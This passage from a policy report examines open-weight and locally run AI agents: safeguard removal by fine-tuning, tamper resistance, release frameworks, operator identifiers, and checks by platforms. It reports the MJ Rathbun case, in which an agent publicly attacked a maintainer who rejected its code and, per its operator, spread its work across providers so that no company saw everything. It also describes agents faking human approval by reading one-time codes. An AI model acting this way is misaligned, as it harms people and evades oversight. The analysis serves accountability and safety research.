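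Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so most people who want such a model do not need the skill to make one. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of these models, and one member described the material as available on a kind of black market. The public radio station WYSU (2026) noted that people can in fact download the models from Hugging Face and GitHub.

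Operators can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. An operator who trains a model on her own code might improve its programming but also make it less cautious without realising it.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Developers have two main ways to make safeguards more durable. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, or they can train the model to resist later modification.

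The best-known experiment on filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Filtering outperformed safeguards that developers add after training by more than a factor of ten, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

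In 2026, Tse and colleagues still considered filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they described two problems with it. First, researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, or how to identify that material reliably at scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and its developer would have to filter far more text. Second, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. This matters a great deal for agents, because an agent with a web browser can look up what its model never learned.

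Filtering training data probably also works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at office work. It would be much harder to leave out whatever teaches a model to find security flaws, because programmers need the same skill to repair their own software.

Training for tamper resistance changes the model rather than its training data. In one approach, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. The aim is to make removal nearly as expensive as training a new model. Current methods fall well short of this, and according to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo them. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have broken leading versions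 of it with as few as ten training examples unrelated to the erased subject.

Developers also have trouble measuring how durable a safeguard is. A safeguard may withstand every attack its designers try and then fail against a slightly different one. Tse and colleagues warn that existing evaluations can make safeguards look stronger than they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper resistance as a research goal. Some researchers have tried confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could withhold at release, but they have done this only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with authorisation, though nobody has yet demonstrated this on a model near the frontier.

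Even a fully durable safeguard would leave much of an agent's behaviour to the operator, who chooses its tools, accounts and instructions. Many harmful uses also require only ordinary abilities. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. An agent that sends thousands of fraudulent messages needs to write politely, track replies and use an email account, just as a useful office assistant does. Durable safeguards are most valuable where the harm depends on rare knowledge, as it does with biological weapons.

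### What a developer can do before release

Because a developer can do so little after publication, Partnership on AI, which held a workshop on the subject in 2024, suggests assessing open models more strictly than hosted ones. The framework by Tse and colleagues turns this idea into a procedure. The developer places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
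| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users or offers only a hosted version for the time being |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The developer judges what the model makes possible, who might misuse it, where it could run and how well society could cope with the harm. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one, because the developer of an open model cannot filter requests or close accounts. The framework gives no formula for combining these judgements, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones.

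To estimate the worst case, the developer has to test both the version it plans to publish and a copy fine-tuned for harmful purposes. OpenAI researchers used this method in 2025 to estimate the biological and cybersecurity risks of open-weight models. The *Singapore Consensus* also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning. The result is only an estimate, because outsiders may later find better methods or give the model better tools. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training, its ability to use tools or the way it plans to release the model.

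The developer then compares the modified copy with what people can already get elsewhere. If other models offer the same help cheaply, one more release adds little risk. But, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, a series of releases that each add a small, acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal, especially as every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. They advise developers to review the cumulative effect from time to time.

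Z.ai used staged access for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security organisations test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered a hosted version. It published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model, but it does not limit what the model can do once the weights are public. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox.

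The framework is voluntary, and one developer's caution may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so the models may not have been equally risky. Still, nothing required the two companies to apply the same standard. CFG proposes common rules under which developers would have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights. The US government's voluntary review of new models would not fill this gap, since it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy,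 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

The framework lists misuse and accidents as risks but omits loss of control, a notable gap for anyone concerned with agents. It omits this risk because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Open release may not make a model more likely to escape human control. But the finding is less convincing about what happens after an escape, because a model on a private machine is harder to detect, as Bollinger and colleagues found, and its developer cannot shut it down.

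A developer can also write better documentation before release. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, but only 376 included specific safety information. Many warnings were too vague to be useful, for example that a model might produce harmful content. They rarely covered what the developer had tested or the conditions under which the safeguards failed. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

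Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would state which earlier models a new one came from, how its developer trained it to behave and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. An operator could use this information to decide whether to let an agent send email or run commands without approval. But the developer would be reporting on its own product and might leave out unfavourable results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by repositories to make such omissions harder.

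Like licence restrictions, a safety card can go out of date or disappear when someone modifies and republishes the model. Chae and colleagues suggest that developers sign their cards cryptographically and that repositories automatically attach the original information to each new version. Both measures depend on people publishing modified models through participating repositories.

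## Can an agent be tied to the person who runs it?

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know who runs it before they can complain to that person or sue them. An agent's credential can identify its operator if the issuer has checked the operator's identity. But an operator who runs an agent on her own machine can leave the credential out. Investigators then have to rely on records from the services the agent used and reports from the people it affected.

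### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and he had reserved this small task for beginners who wanted to learn how to contribute. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

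About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Nobody came forward as its operator. With help from a reader, Shambaugh used public GitHub records to reconstruct what the agent had done that week. It had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in.

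The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously six days after the article appeared. They said they had set up OpenClaw on a virtual machine, with separate accounts for the agent, as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and then mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. They denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were complaining, the operator told it to act more professionally.

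Shambaugh gave odds of 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or review, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The agent's long posts contained obvious factual errors and appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, which supports the first explanation. The agent also apologised later and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a prank. However, the operator could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and nobody outside has seen the agent's logs. The odds are Shambaugh's personal judgement, and he was the agent's target, though he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation in detail.

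The operator also shared what they said was the agent's SOUL.md file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but it contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines were added, so identifying the operator would not have shown how much of the agent's behaviour they had chosen.

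According to the operator, the agent switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. MJ Rathbun was therefore a hybrid agent, and the case is not evidence about fully local ones. Each company would have received the context for the steps its model handled, and one of them presumably processed the article. The companies may also have had the operator's payment details. But Shambaugh did not know which companies were involved, and a private person cannot simply demand such records. An identifier could have told him whom to ask. If the agent had been fully local, he would have had no model company to ask, and GitHub's account records would have mattered much more.

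### What an identifier has to prove

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's running copy, with its own history. The ID contains a unique string and attributes such as who runs the system, which certificates it has and which incidents it has caused.

An ID can mislead in several ways. An attacker can alter it on its way to the recipient, which the paper calls tampering. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes a false ID and attributes it to a trusted author. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and digital signatures protect against ID spoofing. The paper suggests preventing instance spoofing by binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs. This works well when a hosting company does the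 binding, but an operator who runs the agent herself holds the keys and can bind her ID to any output.

Four kinds of identifier offer increasing amounts of proof, though about different things:

| Identifier | Who issues it | What a valid one shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared label | The operator or the agent | Somebody chose to attach the label |
| Signature from a known key | The operator or a hosting company creates the key, and each service decides which keys to recognise | The request came from someone who holds the key |
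| Credential tied to a verified person or firm | A registry, bank, government or login company that has checked the identity | The person or firm authorised the agent |
| Hardware attestation | A chip signs a record of the software, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the chip | A genuine chip loaded a particular program |

### Self-declared labels

A label can be a line in a profile, a note at the end of a message or a header on a web request. The operator can delete it or copy one from another agent.

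MJ Rathbun's online presence labeled it as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent before the article appeared, but the label did not lead him to the operator. The agent's later statements did not help either. In one GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also named itself as that operator.

Services that apply stricter rules only to declared agents give operators a reason not to declare them. Matplotlib's rule, for example, applies to contributions made without a human involved, so an operator who wanted her agent's code accepted would do better to hide the agent.

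*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that an agent's ID include a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its hash, so an operator could quote the hash of the original Qwen while running a version without its safeguards. The hash is useful only if someone other than the operator confirms which file the machine is using.

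### Signatures and Web Bot Auth

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Web Bot Auth applies this method to bots that visit websites. The network company Cloudflare began promoting it in 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has taken it up.

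Whoever runs the agent first publishes a public key in a directory on a website they control. When the agent visits another site, its software signs parts of the request, including the site's name and an expiry time, and states where the directory is. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the matching private key. The expiry time and site name prevent an eavesdropper from reusing the signature for long or on another site.

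The protocol suits companies that host agents. OpenAI, for example, signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, so a website can tell them from an impostor's. The signature shows that OpenAI's service sent the request, but not which customer asked for it. Someone who runs her own agent can also create a key and publish it on her website. Her signature would show that the same key holder had returned, but a site that had never seen the key would learn little about her.

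A person running an agent can send its requests without a signature, or have it use an ordinary browser under her own login. She cannot forge OpenAI's signature without its private key. But she can create a new key and register a new web address whenever the old one gets a bad reputation, and she can use one key for several different agents.

In the MJ Rathbun case, a signature would have added little on GitHub, because the agent was already logged in to an account there. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls such an account a local identifier, which works only within one system, whereas a global identifier works anywhere on the internet. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If it had signed its requests to both sites with the same key, investigators could have connected the two accounts, provided both sites kept and shared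 the signatures.

Shambaugh improvised something similar to check the claims of anyone who said they ran the agent. He asked them to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved that they controlled the account while letting them stay anonymous.

### Credentials tied to a person or firm

To connect an agent with a legal person, someone has to check who the operator is and then link that identity to the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A bank that has already verified its customer could do it, as could a government with a digital identity scheme or a company whose accounts people use to log in elsewhere. Whoever does it could publicly confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent, and give the name only to an authorised investigator.

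*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, links an agent to a person through a signed certificate. The person signs a certificate that contains the agent's public key, the kinds of action it may take, the most it may spend without approval and an expiry date. A shop that receives the certificate checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the agent is acting within its permissions. The shop must already know and trust the person's public key. Otherwise, the certificate proves only that the holder of an unknown key has authorised the agent's key.

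An operator who controls the machine can leave out this kind of credential as easily as any other. She can also obtain one honestly and then replace the model behind it, or lend the credential to someone else. The risk that a borrower will damage the lender's reputation discourages lending by people who value theirs. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that an operator could use her own ID to buy something and pass it on, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor, and that this is hard to track or prevent. Stolen credentials are more serious, because investigators may accuse an innocent person who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. For this reason, Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

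A verified credential would have helped Shambaugh more than any other identifier. The agent's blog posts, comments and code all went through GitHub, so a verified GitHub account would have covered everything he complained about. GitHub could have passed his complaint to the operator on the first day, and a court could have ordered GitHub to reveal the operator's name. The credential would not have stopped the agent from writing the article, but an operator who knew that others could find them might have supervised the agent more closely.

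### Hardware attestation

Some computer chips can produce signed evidence of which software a machine has loaded. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate for it. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each program. An outside party can then send the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes to show that the record is fresh. The outside party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts.

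Attestation could show that an operator is running the original Qwen model, which a hash in a self-declared label cannot do. This check suits a fully local agent better than a hybrid one, because the model and the framework are on the same machine. But the machine needs suitable hardware, and Nvidia introduced the relevant security features on its data-centre chips, not on the gaming cards that many home users have. The outside party also needs a list of acceptable software, which would be hard to maintain for OpenClaw because its users constantly modify it.

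The operator can decline to provide the evidence, or use approved software on one machine to relay messages from an unapproved agent on another. With physical access and enough skill, she may also be able to extract the chip's key, as academic researchers did with Intel server processors in the 2025 TEE.fail attack. Even a genuine record of the software does not show what the operator will ask it to do.

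For MJ Rathbun, attestation could have shown which version of OpenClaw was running and, if the record included SOUL.md, whether someone had changed that file. This might have helped Shambaugh understand how the agent became so combative. The operator's machine could not have attested to the models, which ran on other companies' servers, and attestation would not have revealed the operator's name.

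### Free certificates for self-run agents

If important services start to require identifiers, people who run their own agents will need a simple way to get them. Otherwise they may have to switch to a large company's agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that this company might log far more than necessary or fail to support the user's language. They suggest a free, automatic certificate service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that helped make encrypted web connections the norm. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that the service could work with popular software for running models, so that users could request and attach an ID without much technical knowledge. The paper leaves the practical details to later work.

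Let's Encrypt can issue website certificates for free because it checks only that the applicant controls the web address. The website's software requests a certificate and then answers a challenge from Let's Encrypt, for instance by placing a particular file on the site. This does not prove who the applicant is or whether the site is honest, so fraudulent sites can obtain certificates too.

An equivalent service for agents could cheaply confirm that an applicant controls a key. Its certificates would offer about as much proof as Web Bot Auth. Connecting the key to a named person would require checking identity documents or an existing verified account, which costs money and reduces the operator's privacy. Confirming that the agent is safe would be harder still. The free service would therefore keep self-run agents from being shut out, but it would not by itself make their operators easier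 to find.

Certificates can do harm when their issuers don't check everything they certify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified the privacy policies of websites but often did not carry out the checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate, and operators of dubious agents might have the same incentive.

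### Registration and the A-corp

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that agents need a public register like the ones for companies and cars. She calls it "glib" to say that the user is responsible for an agent, because people who deal with the agent may have no way to identify the user. A company has to register an address where others can serve legal papers, so someone with a claim need not track down the shareholders. Her proposal would similarly require agents to have public, lasting identification. If legislators make users or developers liable, the register would link each agent to an accountable person or business.

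Hadfield would also require people and businesses that deal with an agent to verify its registration, much as employers already have to check that a new employee may work in the country. Revoking a registration could then work as an off-switch, because law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent. A self-run agent would lose those customers and suppliers, though it could keep running. An agent that trades for profit would quickly lose its value to the operator, but one that posts insults on its own website could continue much as before.

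Other scholars would go further and give agents a legal form of their own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) divide the problem into "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a human, and "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another. In their hypothetical example, many agents cooperate on a home network and end up breaking into a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents, built on a Qwen model, no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the decisive step.

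One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate unique to the company, and the law would disregard any act without one. The owners would have to be identifiable, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

The argument about thick identity rests on incentives. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would own these resources. The agents in charge would therefore give authority only to other agents with the same goals, since a mistake could lose them the company's assets. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, and Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving ones to behave as coherent units that respond to the threat of damages. This argument depends on agents planning far ahead and being unable to easily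 get resources outside the company. It fits a fully local agent poorly, because the operator has already paid for the hardware and the agent can keep running without earning anything.

The A-corp works best where an agent needs legal recognition, for example to take out a loan. MJ Rathbun did not need its article to be recognised as a valid corporate act, and the article would have harmed Shambaugh just as much without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough, but enforcing a mandate would still require finding the operators who ignored it.

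Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* in August, report that Argentina's Congress was considering a bill for companies of this kind and that Delaware had introduced a similar proposal in July. They doubt that legal personhood is necessary, because existing liability and company law can already hold people accountable for what agents do. They also warn that owners might use personhood to shift liability onto the agent.

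The *AI Frontiers* article presents a more modest design, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An operator would register her agent with a third-party registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would mean little to most people, but the registry could link it to a responsible person. The agent could also have a profile listing its models, permissions and past evaluations. A shop could ignore the identifier for a small purchase, check only that it exists for a larger one, and ask for parts of the profile before a risky transaction.

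This system would need no new law or government body, so it could start sooner than a public register but would also have a narrower reach. Hadfield notes in her paper that private registries can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction. Someone an agent defames on its website may be neither a member nor a party.

Copying is also a problem for all these registries. Hadfield and colleagues write that a good system must keep track of agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds. A hosting company can count the copies it starts, but an operator can duplicate a local agent by copying a folder. If the folder contains the agent's private key, both copies can present the same credential. The registry would still identify the right person, but not which copy had acted.

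### The privacy objection

Many people run agents locally for privacy, and a compulsory identifier could undermine that privacy by creating a record of their work elsewhere. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents do much of a person's daily business, information about the agent is practically information about the person. Websites could track an agent's ID from site to site, as advertisers track people with cookies. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that governments could force an issuer to name users and that services might unfairly exclude people because of their agents' records. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can also endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

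Defenders of identifiers reply that an operator can be traceable without being publicly named. In the *AI Frontiers* proposal, a neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. The identifiers would also be "pairwise". In existing login systems, each website receives a different pairwise identifier for the same user, so two websites cannot use the identifiers to combine their records.

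These measures protect operators from curious websites better than from governments or thieves. Somebody still holds the list that connects agents with people, and a thief or an overreaching official needs only that list. Identifiers are also meant partly to help two victims discover that the same agent harmed them both. Pairwise identifiers make this harder, because the victims would have to go through the registry.

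Another reply is to require identification only for consequential actions. Hadfield and colleagues mention opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly recommends limited experiments in which agents without an ID can still access services. This would spare most operators the requirement, but it would probably have missed MJ Rathbun, which only submitted code and published a blog post. A rule that covered such an agent would also have to cover a great deal of ordinary speech. Shambaugh favours these broader requirements, including that agents be traceable to their owners and that platforms enforce this.

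### Finding an operator without an identifier

Bollinger and colleagues found that a fully local agent leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. The machine's operating system can record which files and programs the agent uses, but an investigator needs access to the machine to read those records. When the agent goes online, its traffic uses the same protocols as a person's browser. Agents issue commands to web pages in a more structured way than people do, but this difference is shrinking as agents improve.

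The remaining evidence is mostly the agent's effect on other people's systems. An agent that writes software leaves a history of changes in public repositories, and sometimes security flaws or passwords it published by mistake. One interviewee suggested collecting "fingerprints", such as the web addresses or cloud companies that agents tend to choose, or odd emojis in their status messages. Another warned that repositories may become less informative because programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves when they do not trust its quality.

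Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity over several days as low-value evidence because it is easy to imitate. Shambaugh relied on such activity, a 59-hour run, when he concluded that software was acting on its own. His case is stronger than the rating suggests because he also considered the speed and style of the writing. But a person could have scheduled the posts, and either way the pattern could not have identified the operator.

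The operator's own message was probably more revealing. It had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, unlike the agent's posts, which suggested that a person had written it in a word processor. Shambaugh also found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but chose not to publish them. He would have had much less evidence if the operator had stayed silent.

One software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that distinguishing agents from humans by their technical traces would be "futile". The engineer recommended investigating agents with the methods that already work against human offenders. Investigators would ask the services an agent used for account details, payment records and network addresses. *IDs for AI Systems* says that in scam call cases, the police could often trace the network address through an internet company, and an ID would mainly save them time. This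 assumes that the address leads back to the operator. Someone who hides their address and pays with untraceable money can defeat the search, whether or not they use an agent.

The search also cannot begin until somebody notices the harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that people and other agents report incidents, and says these reports would be especially useful for locally run agents because no intermediary can monitor them. A report could preserve the agent's account name, its messages, the time and any identifier it presented. Shambaugh's posts served much the same purpose. He asked for help in one of them, and a reader showed him how to analyse the GitHub data. The operator came forward after the story had spread. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then went inactive.

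Most victims of AI agents will not attract much attention. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but Bollinger and colleagues note that these databases accept reports only from humans and that no government or company is committed to investigating the reports. Agents could also flood the databases with convincing false reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity checks on people who file reports might reduce this problem, though the checks could also deter some genuine victims. They leave open which organisation should respond when a reported agent runs on someone's own computer.

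## Can the websites and services that agents use do the checking?

An agent on a private computer can write, calculate and plan without anyone's permission. But it has to use someone else's service to buy a ticket, move money, publish a post or submit code, and that service can set conditions. Platform verification means the checks that a website, bank or other service makes before it lets an agent act. These checks can work equally well whether the model runs in a data centre or on the operator's own computer.

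In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed that online services require visibility measures from agents. Some services have their own reasons to check. Banks have a legal duty to identify their customers, and a shop that accepts a fraudulent payment can lose both the goods and the money. But services mostly check accounts and payments, so they learn little about the software using the account.

### One purchase, step by step

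Suppose the operator who fixed the date bug asks her fully local agent to buy a computer cooling fan for no more than $60. A shop that had adopted every available check might handle the order like this.

An agent sends a shop a request that identifies it as software and carries a digital signature. The shop checks the signature and looks for the agent's key on its list of accepted keys. If the key isn't on the list, the shop can refuse the agent or let it browse but not buy.

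The shop then needs proof of the operator's permission. The agent presents a certificate she has signed, which allows it to spend up to $60. The fan costs $48, so the order is within the limit. Her bank or card company can confirm that the signature is hers.

Next, the shop sends the order to the card network with a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only in narrow circumstances. The network passes it to her bank, which checks her balance and looks for signs of fraud. The bank may ask her to confirm the purchase on her phone. The shop, the network and the bank can each refuse the purchase.

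Finally, the shop stores the order and the certificate, and the bank stores the payment and any confirmation. If 40 fans arrive, this evidence can help show whether she allowed the order, the shop ignored her limit or somebody stole the agent's key. The agent cannot alter these records, but it could overwrite OpenClaw's logs on her disk.

Nobody in this sequence learns which model chose the fan or whether someone had removed its safeguards. The shop learns only that an identifiable customer authorised the purchase, which is enough information to sell a fan.

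The agent could also avoid most of these steps by opening the shop's website in the operator's usual browser, where she is already logged in and has a stored card. The shop would see a returning customer and the bank a familiar card, so nobody would know to ask for the agent's credential. The bank's fraud checks would still apply.

### Admitting only agents with credentials

A service can close this second route by blocking all automated visitors except agents that identify themselves. The large card networks have begun to build the credentials this requires. Mastercard's Agent Pay, introduced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token tied to a particular customer's permission, so the agent never handles the card number. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, using the same technique as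 Web Bot Auth.

These schemes suit companies that offer one agent to many customers. The network can examine the company once, and a shop that recognises the company's key can reach all of that company's users. An operator who builds her own agent brings the shop only one customer, and the network would have to examine software that she may change the next day.

Judging how far the schemes reach requires knowing what share of agents' purchases arrive with a valid credential. General figures on AI shopping are a poor substitute. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 23% of Americans had made purchases using AI in a 30-day period. That estimate could include people who asked a chatbot for advice and then paid as usual, and it does not separate agents with credentials from agents without them.

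Some sites publish a rule for agents. In July 2025 the e-commerce company Shopify added a notice to the robots.txt files of its merchants' shops, which tell automated visitors what they may do. The notice barred agents from completing a payment without a final review by a person. Such a rule is easy to publish, but an agent can ignore it, and the shop then has to detect the agent by other means.

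### Asking for a human

A service can let agents do routine tasks but require a person to approve risky ones. A bank might let an agent read a balance but require the customer's fingerprint before sending money to a new recipient. This check works even if the bank can't tell an agent from a human, because the bank requires the fingerprint from everyone.

A service's check for human approval is less reliable if the agent can supply the proof itself. Many services send a one-time code by text message or email. An agent framework that can read its operator's messages can enter the code itself, and the service will record a human approval that never took place. A passkey that needs a fingerprint on a separate device is harder for software to use alone. Even then, an operator who receives dozens of confirmation requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

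Some services go further and check identity documents, usually by comparing a photograph of a passport with a live picture of the applicant. They then have a name to follow up if something goes wrong. But a forum or a small shop may end up storing passport scans, which are valuable to thieves.

Researchers have proposed personhood credentials as a more private alternative. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a valid credential without revealing her name or which credential is hers. Each website sees a different pseudonym, as with pairwise identifiers, but a site can tell when the same person tries to open a second account there. World ID is a system of this type that uses iris scans to check that each person enrols only once.

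Personhood credentials are mainly useful for limiting how many accounts each person can open. If a site doesn't require them, someone running a hundred agents can open a hundred accounts, and an agent that loses one account can start again with another. Requiring them holds each person to one account, or a few, and makes bans last. With that requirement, the maintainers who dealt with MJ Rathbun could have kept its operator out for good without learning the operator's identity. However, a credential doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard, because an operator can obtain one honestly and let her agent use the account.

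People can sell or lend these credentials, and some poor people would have good reason to. A site that requires them would also exclude anyone the issuer cannot or will not enrol. Both problems become more serious as more services require a credential, because losing one or being refused one would shut a person out of much of ordinary life.

### False alarms

A site that treats people and agents differently has to decide which visitors to challenge. Signed agents are easy to recognise. For other visitors, the site needs a detector that uses signals such as mouse movements, timing and network addresses, and the detector will make mistakes.

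In a hypothetical example, a site receives 10,000 sessions, of which 8,000 come from people, 1,600 from signed agents and 400 from unsigned agents. Its detector catches 90% of the unsigned agents (360 sessions) and wrongly flags 2% of the people (160 sessions). Despite that low error rate, people make up 31% of the 520 flagged sessions. The other 40 unsigned agents get through.

The 31% depends on both the detector and how many people and unsigned agents visit. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

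| Invented scenario | Unsigned agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 360 | 160 | 31% |
| Half of the unsigned agents start signing | 180 | 160 | 47% |
| The detector catches only 50% of unsigned agents | 200 | 160 | 44% |
| The detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of people | 360 | 40 | 10% |

The second row shows that a flag becomes less reliable when credentials succeed. As honest operators adopt signatures, fewer unsigned agents remain, but the detector still flags the same number of people by mistake. The third row shows what could happen as agents get better at using websites the way people do.

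The harm from flagging people by mistake depends on what the site does next. If it asks flagged visitors for a fingerprint, the 160 people lose a few seconds. Closing accounts would lose the site 160 customers in order to stop 360 agents, many of which may also have been shopping for customers. The same people may be flagged repeatedly, because someone who uses a screen reader, voice control or a privacy tool can look unusual to a detector on every visit.

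### Checking the action instead of the agent

Before hospitals and pharmacies accept a prescription, they check the doctor's licence, the patient's record and the other drugs the patient takes, but they do not monitor the doctor's reasoning. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI agents. An agent can plan without restriction, but it has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. A separate program, the hub, carries out or authorises those actions only after independent sources have confirmed the necessary facts.

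In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells the hub that it intends to release new software to the public. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent then goes to one service that runs the software's tests, another that records code reviews and a third that scans for security flaws. Each service returns a signed statement with its findings, the identifier and an expiry time.

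The agent brings the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, confirms that every statement belongs to this request and rejects any that have expired. It then applies a fixed rule. In the example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must approve, no review comments may remain open, and the scan must find no serious flaws. If any condition fails, the hub refuses the request. Either way, it records the decision in a log that makes later changes detectable.

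The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse earlier test results, because they contain a different identifier. For a fully local agent, this design has a considerable advantage over the credential schemes because the hub does not need information about which model the agent uses, who trained it or whether it still refuses harmful requests. A home-built agent therefore faces the same conditions as one from a large company.

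However, the design works only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. Salfeld-Nebgen assumes that the agent holds no credentials for it, but an operator running the agent on her own computer can give it the password for publishing the software, which lets it skip the hub. The service that receives the request therefore has to enforce the rule. A code-hosting site can do this for a shared project by accepting only changes that have passed tests and received two approvals, whoever submits them. The approvals provide little protection if the operator controls both reviewers' accounts, so the site may still need a way to check that accounts belong to different people.

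Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other weaknesses. A signature proves that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. A fact can change between the check and the action, although short expiry times reduce this risk. An agent can also divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Gathering evidence takes time and money, so the method is poorly suited to routine actions. It is still a proof of concept, with no results from a working hospital or software company.

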